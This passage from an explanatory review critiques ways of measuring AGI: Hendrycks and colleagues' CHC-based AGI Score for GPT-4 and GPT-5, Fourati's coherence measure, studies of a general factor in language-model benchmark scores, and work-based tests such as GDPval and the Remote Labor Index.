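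CHC theory can still be a useful checklist. Reynolds notes that it can stop a battery from consisting entirely of one familiar kind of task, but that using it this way does not show that machine abilities are structured like human ones. Showing that would require separate evidence of measurement invariance. Whether AI scores share a general factor is also an open question. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that AI researchers have argued about it largely without using the psychological literature. Google DeepMind has since proposed its own list of abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

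### GPT-4 and GPT-5 in 2025

The table gives the points that each model earned out of ten for each ability, with one example of the tasks involved.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
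| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story after two days' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
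| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech with background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say quickly which of two numbers is larger | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's 30-point gain came mostly from better reasoning, mathematics and handling of sound and images. Neither model could store new long-term memories, and both often made up facts.

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%. Its summary table lists five points for the model's working memory, but the detailed results add up to four. Hendrycks and colleagues use the corrected 57% on their website, which still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Both models are now old, so the profiles are best read as a snapshot of 2025.

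### How testers award the points

Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task and give examples instead of publishing a fixed exam, and they invite anyone to try similar questions on a system and judge the answers. For many tasks, they also name an existing test and a minimum score. For instance, a model can show proficiency in chemistry by getting the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take for university credit. A model gets full marks for science if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology.

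The battery measures induction, or working out a general rule from examples, with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. The researchers keep two private sets of these puzzles, each in pictures and in words. In each format, a system gets no points for scoring below the median person, one point for reaching the median, and two for reaching the 90th percentile.

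Other parts of the battery are scored more crudely. A model gets the four points for avoiding made-up facts only if its error rate is below 5% on a set of short factual questions, so a model that cut its rate from 50% to 6% would gain nothing. Visual perception has five tasks, including captioning images and spotting impossible events in videos. A system gets two points for being proficient at one task and four for all five, so being proficient at four earns no more than being proficient at one. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while a natural voice and smooth conversation are worth three. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting is one of many possible.

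Much of the grading depends on judgement. The battery sets no numerical threshold for sounding natural or keeping a beat, and the researchers expect graders to arrive at different totals. They leave readers to decide whether a grader has been reasonable. Graders may also replace the named tests with better ones as these appear. The researchers regard passing a named dataset as necessary, but usually not sufficient, for showing that a system can do the task.

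This flexibility makes sense because a task description is harder to train for than a fixed list of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues also tell graders to check for contamination by rewording questions or using similar ones. But they describe the AGI Score as "standardized", which normally means everyone gets comparable questions under the same conditions. If one grader gave a model 57% and another gave its successor 65%, some of the difference could come from the graders. The paper gives no figures for how closely two graders agree, and it reports the points awarded but not the models' answers or raw scores.

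### Working memory and the ability to see

Hendrycks and colleagues say that psychologists designed human test batteries to isolate distinct abilities. GPT-5's working memory score is a good way to check whether the adapted battery does this too. Two of the ten points are for text, and GPT-5 earned both. It therefore lost all six of its missing points on the other tasks, which use sound, images, video or a combination:

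- **Sound:** 0 out of 2
- **Images and video:** 1 out of 4
- **Combinations:** 1 out of 2

These tasks require a lot besides memory. In one, the system has to edit a photograph to remove a dock and one of three birds while leaving everything else unchanged. A model that can't edit images will fail, however good its memory is. Another is to repeat a sentence in a deeper voice and make it sound like a question. One point depends on answering questions about a film of up to three hours, and a system that can't process the film doesn't earn it. GPT-5's low score could equally reflect poor memory, poor perception, or an inability to produce the right kind of output.

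The text tasks have the opposite fault, because they may require hardly any memory. A typical task gives the model the list 10, 20, 30 and asks it to add 40 and reverse the order. The list stays in view while the model answers, so Hou and colleagues would not treat similar digit tests as measures of memory capacity.

GPT-4 got full marks for working memory in text as well. Yet the paper partly attributes GPT-4's trouble with reading long documents and proofreading to "imprecise working memory", and the model lost points for that trouble under reading and writing rather than under textual working memory.

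Sight and hearing affect much more of the total score than the two abilities named after them. By the published weights, about a third of the 100 points depend on images, sound or video, so a text-only system could score no more than about 66%, however well it reasoned. A psychologist testing a deaf adult would normally omit or replace the listening tests, since scoring them as zero would understate the person's intelligence. It is reasonable to require an AGI to see and hear, but low scores for those two abilities would be enough to show that a system can't, and this battery also lowers the system's scores for memory and reasoning.

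Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the ten abilities are "deeply interdependent" and that many of their tests measure several together. Their example is understanding a film, which takes hearing, vision and working memory. Most real tasks also combine abilities, but this overlap means that the profile is not a set of ten separate measurements. A control test would help identify which ability caused a failure. If a model fails to edit a picture from memory, the tester could ask for the same edit with the picture and instructions in view. A second failure would suggest that memory was not the main problem.

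The researchers come close to this by giving Raven's puzzles in both words and pictures, but they report only that GPT-5 earned two of the four points for induction. It might have reasoned perfectly in words and failed with the pictures, or done moderately well with both.

### What the speed score measures

Speed has ten parts worth one point each. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 3, earning the points for reading, writing and arithmetic but losing the seven for searching and comparing, several kinds of reaction time, and moving a pointer. The researchers explain that GPT-4 lost those points because it could not handle images or sound, while GPT-5 could handle both but was slow.

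Images and sound cannot easily explain all the lost points. Every published example for "comparison speed" is in text, such as saying whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger, or which of two words comes first in the alphabet. GPT-5 got no points for comparison speed, but it got one for quickly doing arithmetic like 9 × 10 × 11.

The most likely explanation is the delay before GPT-5 starts to answer, which counts towards its time. Most people need about a second to compare two numbers, so a model that takes two seconds to begin is already slower than they are. The delay hardly matters when the task is to copy as much text as possible in a minute, because the model writes far faster than any typist once it starts. The paper does not give the response times that would confirm this.

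The delay depends on the company's computers and the internet connection as well as on how long the model spends reasoning. OpenAI could raise GPT-5's score on some of these tests by running it on faster chips, without improving its knowledge or reasoning. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) cites evidence that limited processing speed can hold back reasoning and learning in people, but a slow server delays a language model's answer without making it worse. The speed score is useful for choosing a voice assistant, but it is weak evidence about general intelligence.

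### Human norms without a human sample

People's scores on an intelligence test are meaningful because psychologists have given the test to large samples of people and studied what the results predict. A machine's score on the same test lacks that evidence. In the battery's test of naming objects quickly, one condition uses the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word. They slow down when the word "red" appears in blue, because they can't help reading it. To earn the point, a system must slow down by less than 90 milliseconds. A program that took exactly ten seconds over every word would meet this condition despite being very slow at naming colours.

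Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of these differences. They say that Raven's puzzles are not a strong indicator of an AI system's overall intelligence, and treat them as a direct measure of abstract induction. This narrower claim also needs evidence, since Beger and colleagues found models solving similar puzzles with rules that missed the intended concept. Hendrycks and colleagues also admit that generating an image is a direct computation for a machine and a mental skill for a person, but they include it as a proxy for imagination without offering evidence that it is a good one.

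The lack of a human baseline is a more basic problem. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a phrase like "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks in great detail and name well-educated adults as the humans, but they do not report giving the whole battery to any. They set the standard for each part separately, and it varies a lot:

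- For speed and fluency, a system has to match an average or typical well-educated adult.
- For several subjects, the suggested standard is the top Advanced Placement grade, which about a fifth of exam-takers or fewer achieve.
- For full marks on Raven's puzzles, it has to reach the 90th percentile.
- For full marks in mathematics, it needs to solve competition problems and do multivariable calculus.

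Many graduates would fail some of these tests. A person who did better than 89% of people on Raven's puzzles would get only half marks for induction. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered the whole battery, not just someone with a degree. But this is stricter than their definition, which only requires an AI to match a well-educated adult. If such adults scored 75% on average, a system could match them in every area and still fall 25 points short of "AGI".

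Giving the battery to a few hundred graduates would show how large this gap is. It would also show whether the tasks are fair, since the examples are all in English and some depend on American popular culture. The researchers acknowledge both limits and suggest adapting the tests for other languages and cultures.

### Tools and "capability contortions"

Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools such as web search from several parts of the battery, including common sense, arithmetic and long-term memory. They want to prevent what they call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to make up for a serious weakness in another and so looks more general than it is.

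Hendrycks and colleagues give two main examples. Developers often put large amounts of text, such as all the code for a program, into a model's context window (the material it can consider at once) because the model can't remember the code from one session to the next. They argue that this is expensive and won't work for tasks that involve weeks of accumulated experience. Developers also connect models to search engines, which hides the models' unreliable recall of facts and doesn't give them a lasting memory of their own experiences.

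This is a reasonable rule for a memory test, since people can't bring notes to one. Each long-term memory task starts a new session, usually after two days or a week of other experience, so the original material is out of view. The system might have to remember a phone number, the plot of a film, or a user's request to sign emails in a particular way. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all of these tasks.

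The researchers have no clear rule for identifying a contortion. GPT-5 took the tests in "Auto" mode, which lets it write out intermediate steps (chain of thought) before it answers. This also uses a strength, producing text, to make up for a weakness, solving a hard problem in one go. If heavy computation and inefficiency count against long contexts, they should count against chain of thought too, but the researchers object to long thinking only in the speed tests.

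They also make an exception to the ban on search. One point is for knowledge of current affairs, such as who is president of the United States, and the researchers specify that search should be on when testing it. Without search, a model would know nothing that happened after its training ended, which is the kind of missing memory they object to using search to hide.

Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that chain of thought happens within the model, much as a person thinks silently, while a search engine is a separate product. That distinction works for GPT-5 but may not work for later systems. The researchers say that a proper long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters. They do not say whether a file of notes that the system writes and rereads would count, even if it led to the same answers two days later.

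As ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses, testers could report one score with tools and one without.

### How much a zero should count

The AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one area can offset weakness in another, a property called compensability. For example, GPT-5's full marks in mathematics make up for its complete lack of long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall but no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, but this comparison is an argument against adding up the scores as they do.

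Fourati proposes a stricter calculation. It uses the generalised mean, a formula with an adjustable setting, *p*, that controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

AGI_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n separate abilities. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. It is undefined when p is 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which lowers the result for uneven scores even further. A system with scores of 90 and 10 would get 50 from the arithmetic mean, 30 from the geometric mean and 18 from the harmonic mean. A system with two scores of 50 would get 50 from all three.

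Fourati's final "coherence" score is the average of AGI_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. Applied to the profiles in the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, which gave GPT-5 58%, the method produces these results:

| Calculation | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
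| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

Fourati concludes that the arithmetic mean overstates progress, and supports the lower coherence scores by comparing them with other benchmarks. GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to its coherence score of 24% than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. GPT-4's coherence score of 7% is close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning problems.

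These matches are not good evidence, because percentages on different tests are not on a common scale. Fourati's appendix shows GPT-5.1 scoring from 1% to 94% on 17 benchmarks, so one could easily find a benchmark that matched almost any summary score. ARC-AGI-2 results have since risen so fast that a comparison a year later would have looked very different.

### Fourati's arbitrary choice

A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks, and describes this value as a noise floor or the smallest detectable level of competence. The choice of value greatly affects the result. Only the 16% in the next table is Fourati's. The other figures are recalculated from the same ten GPT-5 scores, with only the replacement for its zero in long-term memory storage changed.

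| Replacement for the zero | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One millionth | 16% |
| One thousandth | 31% |
| One hundredth | 39% |
| One tenth | 50% |

A millionth and a hundredth of a normal memory are both almost nothing in practice, but replacing GPT-5's zero for memory with a millionth gives a score of 16%, while a hundredth gives 39%. Using a hundredth also raises the coherence score from 24% to about 36%. If the replacement value should represent the smallest detectable competence, a tenth is easier to defend than a millionth, because the smallest step on the battery is one point out of ten. The scale is also somewhat ambiguous. Fourati's main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, on which replacing a zero with 0.000001 would give about 10%, but the published 16% fits the scale from 0 to 1 in the appendix.

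The result also depends on how psychologists divide abilities. Earlier versions of CHC theory treated long-term memory storage and retrieval as one broad ability. GPT-5 got 0 out of 10 for storage and 4 out of 10 for retrieval, so its combined score would be 4 out of 20, and there would be no zero to replace. If the combined ability counted double, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 50%, and its arithmetic mean would still be 58%.

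Fourati also applied the measure to Gemini 3 Pro's results on the 17 benchmarks, where its lowest score was 23.4%. Its coherence score was 67%, not far below its arithmetic mean of about 72%. GPT-5's much larger drop from arithmetic mean to coherence score on the CHC profile therefore comes mainly from a single zero score and the number substituted for it.

To show what better memory would do, Fourati raised GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30% and labelled the result "GPT-6?". This was a simulation, done before OpenAI released GPT-6. The change adds three points to the arithmetic mean, but by the same recalculation it raises the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. Gaining some lasting memory may well be worth more than three points. But the geometric mean rises so much mostly because one millionth was chosen to stand in for zero, and Fourati offers no evidence about how much more useful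 the system would become.

Fourati's objection to the arithmetic mean is still sound, because a general intelligence should not completely lack an essential ability. A simpler way to enforce this would be to set a minimum score for each ability and report which minimums a system misses. These minimums would also be arbitrary, but readers could see and dispute them more easily than a constant inside a formula.

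A system with full marks in all ten abilities scores 100% whichever average is used, but the choice affects claims about progress, such as the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI. Fourati agrees that no single number can capture general intelligence and recommends reporting the arithmetic mean alongside the stricter measures. The profile that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend is more useful than either, because it shows GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage without anyone having to decide how much weight to give it.

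## The search for a general factor in AI test scores

Hendrycks and colleagues treat a system as more general if it does well at more of their ten abilities. Psychologists instead use "general intelligence" to describe the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Researchers have looked for this pattern in language models since 2023 and have usually found it, often more strongly than in people. The pattern is hard to interpret because models share designs and training data, and newer ones tend to be better at everything.

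### Extracting a factor from correlations

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, a pattern now known as the positive manifold. He proposed that a single general factor explained the correlations. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the average correlation between two mental tests in people as about 0.45 to 0.50.

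Suppose a few hundred people take four tests, two verbal and two spatial, and their scores correlate like this:

| | Vocabulary | History | Rotating shapes | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| History | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rotating shapes | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Mazes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

One way to summarise the table is to find its first principal component. The researcher first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, where variance measures how much people's scores differ. The total variance is then 4. The first component is the weighted sum of the four scores that has the largest variance, provided the squares of the weights add up to 1.

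Every row in this table adds to 2.5, so the best weights are equal, at 0.5 each. The variance of the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, where 10 is the sum of all 16 numbers in the table. The first component therefore accounts for 2.5 ÷ 4, or 62.5%, of the variance. The next best component is the verbal scores minus the spatial ones, which accounts for 17.5%. In real data the rows differ, and tests that correlate more strongly with the others get larger weights.

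Factor analysis is a related method that is meant to exclude whatever is peculiar to one test, including measurement error. For this table, it would attribute 50% of the variance to the general factor instead of 62.5%, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

### A summary or a cause

Spearman thought of the general factor as a kind of mental energy. But a component is only a weighted sum of test scores, and the analysis would produce one whatever had caused the correlations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes the statistical regularity, which is well established in people, from the claim that a single capacity causes it.

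The psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered a different explanation in 1916. Suppose the mind had 100 small, unrelated skills and each test used a random 50 of them. Any two tests would share about 25 skills, and their scores would correlate at about 0.5, even though no general ability existed. Another explanation is that abilities help each other develop, as when reading improves vocabulary.

A general factor also describes how the members of a group differ, not how able any of them is. Researchers have found one in orangutans, dogs and deer. A group of language models that are all poor at everything could have a strong general factor if those slightly better at maths were also slightly better at history. Gignac has proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the positive manifold, so that it could exist at any level of ability. That is consistent with how psychologists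 use "general", but then finding the factor cannot show that a system is as able as people.

### Ilić and Gignac's 591 models

In March 2024 Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-duplicates, which left 591, and chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from CHC theory: reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge.

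All the correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Part of the difference may come from the tests. Many had hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of luck, and none covered spatial ability. But when Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation was still 0.63.

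The rest of their prediction failed. A statistical model with a general factor above the four abilities gave impossible results, including negative variances. They eventually got a good fit with the general factor and one smaller factor that combined knowledge with reading, but they had adjusted this version after seeing the data, so it needs checking on new AI models. Still, like Hou and colleagues' later study, the result does not support sorting machine abilities into human categories.

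Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" because they wanted to see it in spatial as well as verbal tests before calling it intelligence. They also thought the models might be showing achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training, which is hard to tell from intelligence when the problems may not be new to the model. They recall a similar argument about Watson, which IBM designed to compete on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and which beat two of the show's champions in 2011.

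Krakauer's paper describes them as concluding that the factor is achievement, but they left the question open. Their data could hardly have settled it, because two of their three reasoning tests were in mathematics and none used abstract patterns like Raven's puzzles.

### Models as test subjects

The participants in a study of 591 people are largely independent of one another, but most models on Hugging Face are related. Developers usually start with a base model that a large company has released, such as Meta's Llama, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for some purpose. Suppose 300 models descend from base A and 300 from base B, and B is better at both maths and history. Scores in the two subjects would correlate across the 600 models, but nearly all the evidence for the correlation would come from the single comparison between A and B. Reynolds argues more generally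 that shared data or ancestry can make pieces of evidence look more independent than they are.

Ilić and Gignac anticipated this objection. In their strictest sample, they treated models as duplicates if they had the same number of parameters and their names differed by 20 or fewer single-character changes. The results barely changed in looser samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models. However, names are poor evidence of ancestry, since two developers can fine-tune the same base model and give their versions completely different names.

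In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the models available change much faster than people do. Even models from rival companies learn from much of the same internet text, which covers many subjects, so their scores may rise together.

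### How progress over time creates a factor

Later models are usually better at everything, and that is enough to produce a general factor. In this invented example, four models come out each year, and each cell gives a model's maths score followed by its history score:

| Year | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25, 25 | 25, 35 | 35, 25 | 35, 35 |
| 2023 | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 |
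| 2024 | 65, 65 | 65, 75 | 75, 65 | 75, 75 |

Within any year, the correlation between the models' maths and history scores is zero, and the first component accounts for 50% of the variance, the lowest share possible with two tests. Across all 12 models, the correlation is 0.91 and the first component accounts for 96%. If we subtract each year's average from the scores, the correlation across all 12 models falls back to zero.

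Krakauer did something similar with real models. He collected scores, mostly from the companies' own reports, for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half the table was empty, because old models had no scores on new benchmarks and companies had stopped reporting scores on old ones. (The paper gives the filled share as 42%, but its count of 246 cells out of 546 is 45%.) Only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, coding and two levels of mathematics. Among these models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

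Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share of the variance fell to 77%, but all the correlations stayed positive. Steady progress therefore accounted for only part of the factor. The adjustment doesn't remove differences between large and small models that a company releases on the same day, and these differences could also make scores on every benchmark rise together.

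### Did the general factor decline?

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to what happened when he divided the models into four periods, using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 every company was improving its models in the same way, by making them larger and using more data. Companies then began to specialise, for instance in models that reason at length before answering, and abilities that had improved together began to improve separately.

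Four models are far too few to show this. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period, the first component explained 64% or more of the variance about one time in 20, and this would happen more often with four models. Krakauer acknowledges that nobody can test the last period statistically and calls the result descriptive. In the periods he could test, the data supported only one factor. When he added models one by one without dividing them into periods, the first component stayed above 90%.

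Krakauer puts more weight on the change between the second and third periods. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. He says this cannot be an effect of progress over time, because models within a period came out only months apart. But the second period lasted 13 months, twice as long as the third, and by his own estimate scores on the harder mathematics benchmark were rising by 34 percentage points a year. Progress could therefore have inflated the 92% more than the 77%.

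Saturation could also have caused some of the fall. A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model gets close to full marks. The remaining differences then come mostly from luck and faulty questions, so they are unlikely to correlate with anything. Krakauer explains this problem himself, and the average score in his data rose from 59% in the second period to 80% in the third. Specialisation may still have played a part, but this evidence can't separate it from the other causes.

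Krakauer also argues that the general factor hid specialisation. When he removed the first component from the five-benchmark scores, seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, and he concluded that models improve at some things at the expense of others. However, removing the component almost guarantees this result. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must then be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

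The same thing happens in the table of four human tests, where removing the first component changes the correlation between vocabulary and rotating shapes from 0.4 to −0.6. The negative value does not mean that learning words made anyone in the example worse at rotating shapes. Pairs whose correlations stay positive are more informative. In Krakauer's data, these included competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding, but the link between the first pair was much weaker in the third period than in the second.

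### Larger and better-controlled samples

Kearns used 4,395 openly available models and 19 kinds of text problem, from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of each model's number of parameters, so size explains only part of the correlation. A fuller measure of scale that included the amount of training text might explain more.

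Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor in such studies mostly reflects model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the data, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Kearns then added size to the analysis and allowed for the way scores level off near chance and near full marks. This produced two large factors instead, with 41% and 36%. But allowing for the levelling off alone produced almost the same split. The split is therefore better evidence that the shape of the scoring scale affects the results than that the dominant factor reflected size.

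Shared ancestry is harder to control for than model size. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues accounted for it by analysing the fine-tuned descendants of each base model separately and looking for a structure common to these families. Their study covered more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks. In four families of Llama and Qwen models, they found three linked factors. General reasoning influenced the ability to follow instructions, which in turn influenced ability in advanced mathematics.

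Jin and colleagues tested the last link by fine-tuning three models on about 500 examples of following instructions, and the models' scores in advanced mathematics improved. According to the project's web page, some apparent progress in mathematics may be progress in following instructions. The need to follow instructions is an auxiliary task demand of the kind Hu and Frank studied, and it can produce a correlation between two benchmarks that are supposed to measure different things. The general reasoning factor was less stable. When the researchers added two more base models, it became a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions.

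The number of factors also depends on the researcher's choices. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in 29 models and concluded that language models' abilities are "not monolithic". *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight and asked two language models to name them. It used varimax, a method that keeps the factors uncorrelated and tends to spread a general factor across several smaller ones. One researcher can therefore report a general ability and another eight separate skills even when their data are consistent.

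The choice of tests matters just as much. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. They took this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seemed to measure the same thing. They also gave newer models a picture version of Raven's puzzles, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. They tested at most ten models, so the true correlation could be much higher. But if it is close to 0.09, a battery with more visual tests would have a weaker general factor.

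### Measuring generality without a hidden trait

Dhar and colleagues think AI researchers should stop looking for intelligence behind test scores and measure generality directly. They identify three assumptions in existing tests: that a good system should handle many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence (stability), and that intelligence is a real property that explains the scores (realism). They argue that only generality is needed.

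They illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer prepares for all three sports and succeeds. Another assumes that handball and badminton are enough, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands.

The example shows that someone can aim for broad ability without believing in a hidden trait. It doesn't show that the trait is absent, because Dhar and colleagues decided the outcome in advance. They let the first engineer prepare for polo, and they simply state that no single underlying ability could cover all three sports. They also initially define generality as a system's average performance over a range of tasks, but later reject averages in favour of their measure based on difficulty.

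Their case against realism is stronger when applied to the factor studies. A general factor in models' scores could come from shared training text, model size, progress over time or the ability to follow instructions, so it is weak evidence for a single trait called intelligence. A factor can still be useful even if it doesn't cause the scores. Dhar and colleagues say that assuming a hidden trait adds nothing to what the scores already show, but Kearns found that estimates of underlying abilities helped to predict new scores. Kearns held back each of the 19 tasks in turn and predicted the highest scores on it. The mean squared error was 1.16 when the predictions used the models' results on the other tasks and 3.56 when they used model size alone.

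All 19 tasks were multiple-choice text problems from the same collection, so this is a fairly easy prediction. In people, the general factor also predicts education and performance at work. Neither Ilić and Gignac nor Krakauer tested whether their factors predict how well a model does a job.

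## Measures based on paid work and task length

OpenAI's charter, quoted in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Testing for this would require only a fair sample of work, not a general factor or a list of mental abilities. Since 2025, three tests have tried to provide such a sample. OpenAI's GDPval compares AI work with professionals' work, the Remote Labor Index checks whether a client would accept an AI's version of a freelance project, and METR estimates how long a task an AI can finish. All three resemble jobs much more than ARC's puzzles do, and critics mostly argue about how much of a job they leave out.

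### The charter and the $100 billion threshold

The charter leaves out most of what a tester would need to know. "Most" work could mean most occupations, hours or wages, and a system that took over only the best-paid office jobs might score much higher by wages than by hours. The definition does not specify whether physical work counts, which humans the system has to outperform, or whether it must be better, faster or cheaper. It also gives no date, although the work that people pay for has changed since 1800, when it was mainly farm work.

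For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft included a provision that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved (Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the companies added a second trigger in 2023, based on profit. Hanna and Bender give the leaked figure as $100 billion. They call this much better defined than the wording in OpenAI's charter, though they think most definitions of AGI suit the business arrangements of the people who write them.

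Profit is a poor indicator of generality, although accountants can check it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, but nobody considers its advertising software a general intelligence. Profit also depends on competitors. If a rival gave away an equally good system, OpenAI's profits would fall, and its system would be further from meeting the definition of AGI even though the system had not changed. And because the reported test was whether a system *could* generate enough profit, applying it would have required a forecast.

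In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, Huxiu reports. They dropped the AGI clause in April 2026. The Decoder reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032 and that OpenAI pays it royalties until 2030. OpenAI (2026) said the new terms offered greater predictability, which is plausible because neither date depends on AGI.

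### GDPval

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. From each, they chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on computers, which gave them 44 occupations. Professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work. The writers had at least four years' experience and an average of 14, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public. A typical task is to produce a spreadsheet, a report or a set of slides using supplied files.

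To grade a task, another professional from the same occupation compares the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The grader picks the better one or calls them equally good. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

When GDPval launched, the best model scored just under 50%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o, by then more than a year old, scored 13.7%. The top score later rose to roughly 74%. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ran Astra on GDPval tasks and found that it took 24 turns per task, against 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. The number of turns measures efficiency, not whether a professional would prefer the results.

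Ties count in the AI's favour, so the common use of 50% as the point where AI equals the experts is too generous. If a model were exactly as good as the experts, and graders called a fifth of the pairs equal and split the rest evenly, it would score 60%. The score also gives every loss the same weight, whether the AI's report was slightly dull or would have led to a lawsuit against the client.

GDPval tests only job tasks that produce a file. Its occupations include concierges, shipping clerks and police supervisors, who spend much of the day dealing with people. Even for accounting work, someone else has already defined the task, found the documents and written the instructions. OpenAI acknowledges this limit and plans tests with more interaction. Its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, draws the modest conclusion from the scores that people can hand some of their work to a model and spend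 their time on something more valuable. That conclusion is reasonable, but it claims much less than the charter's definition of AGI requires.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields, took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth about $200, according to Scale AI. In one project, a client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone.

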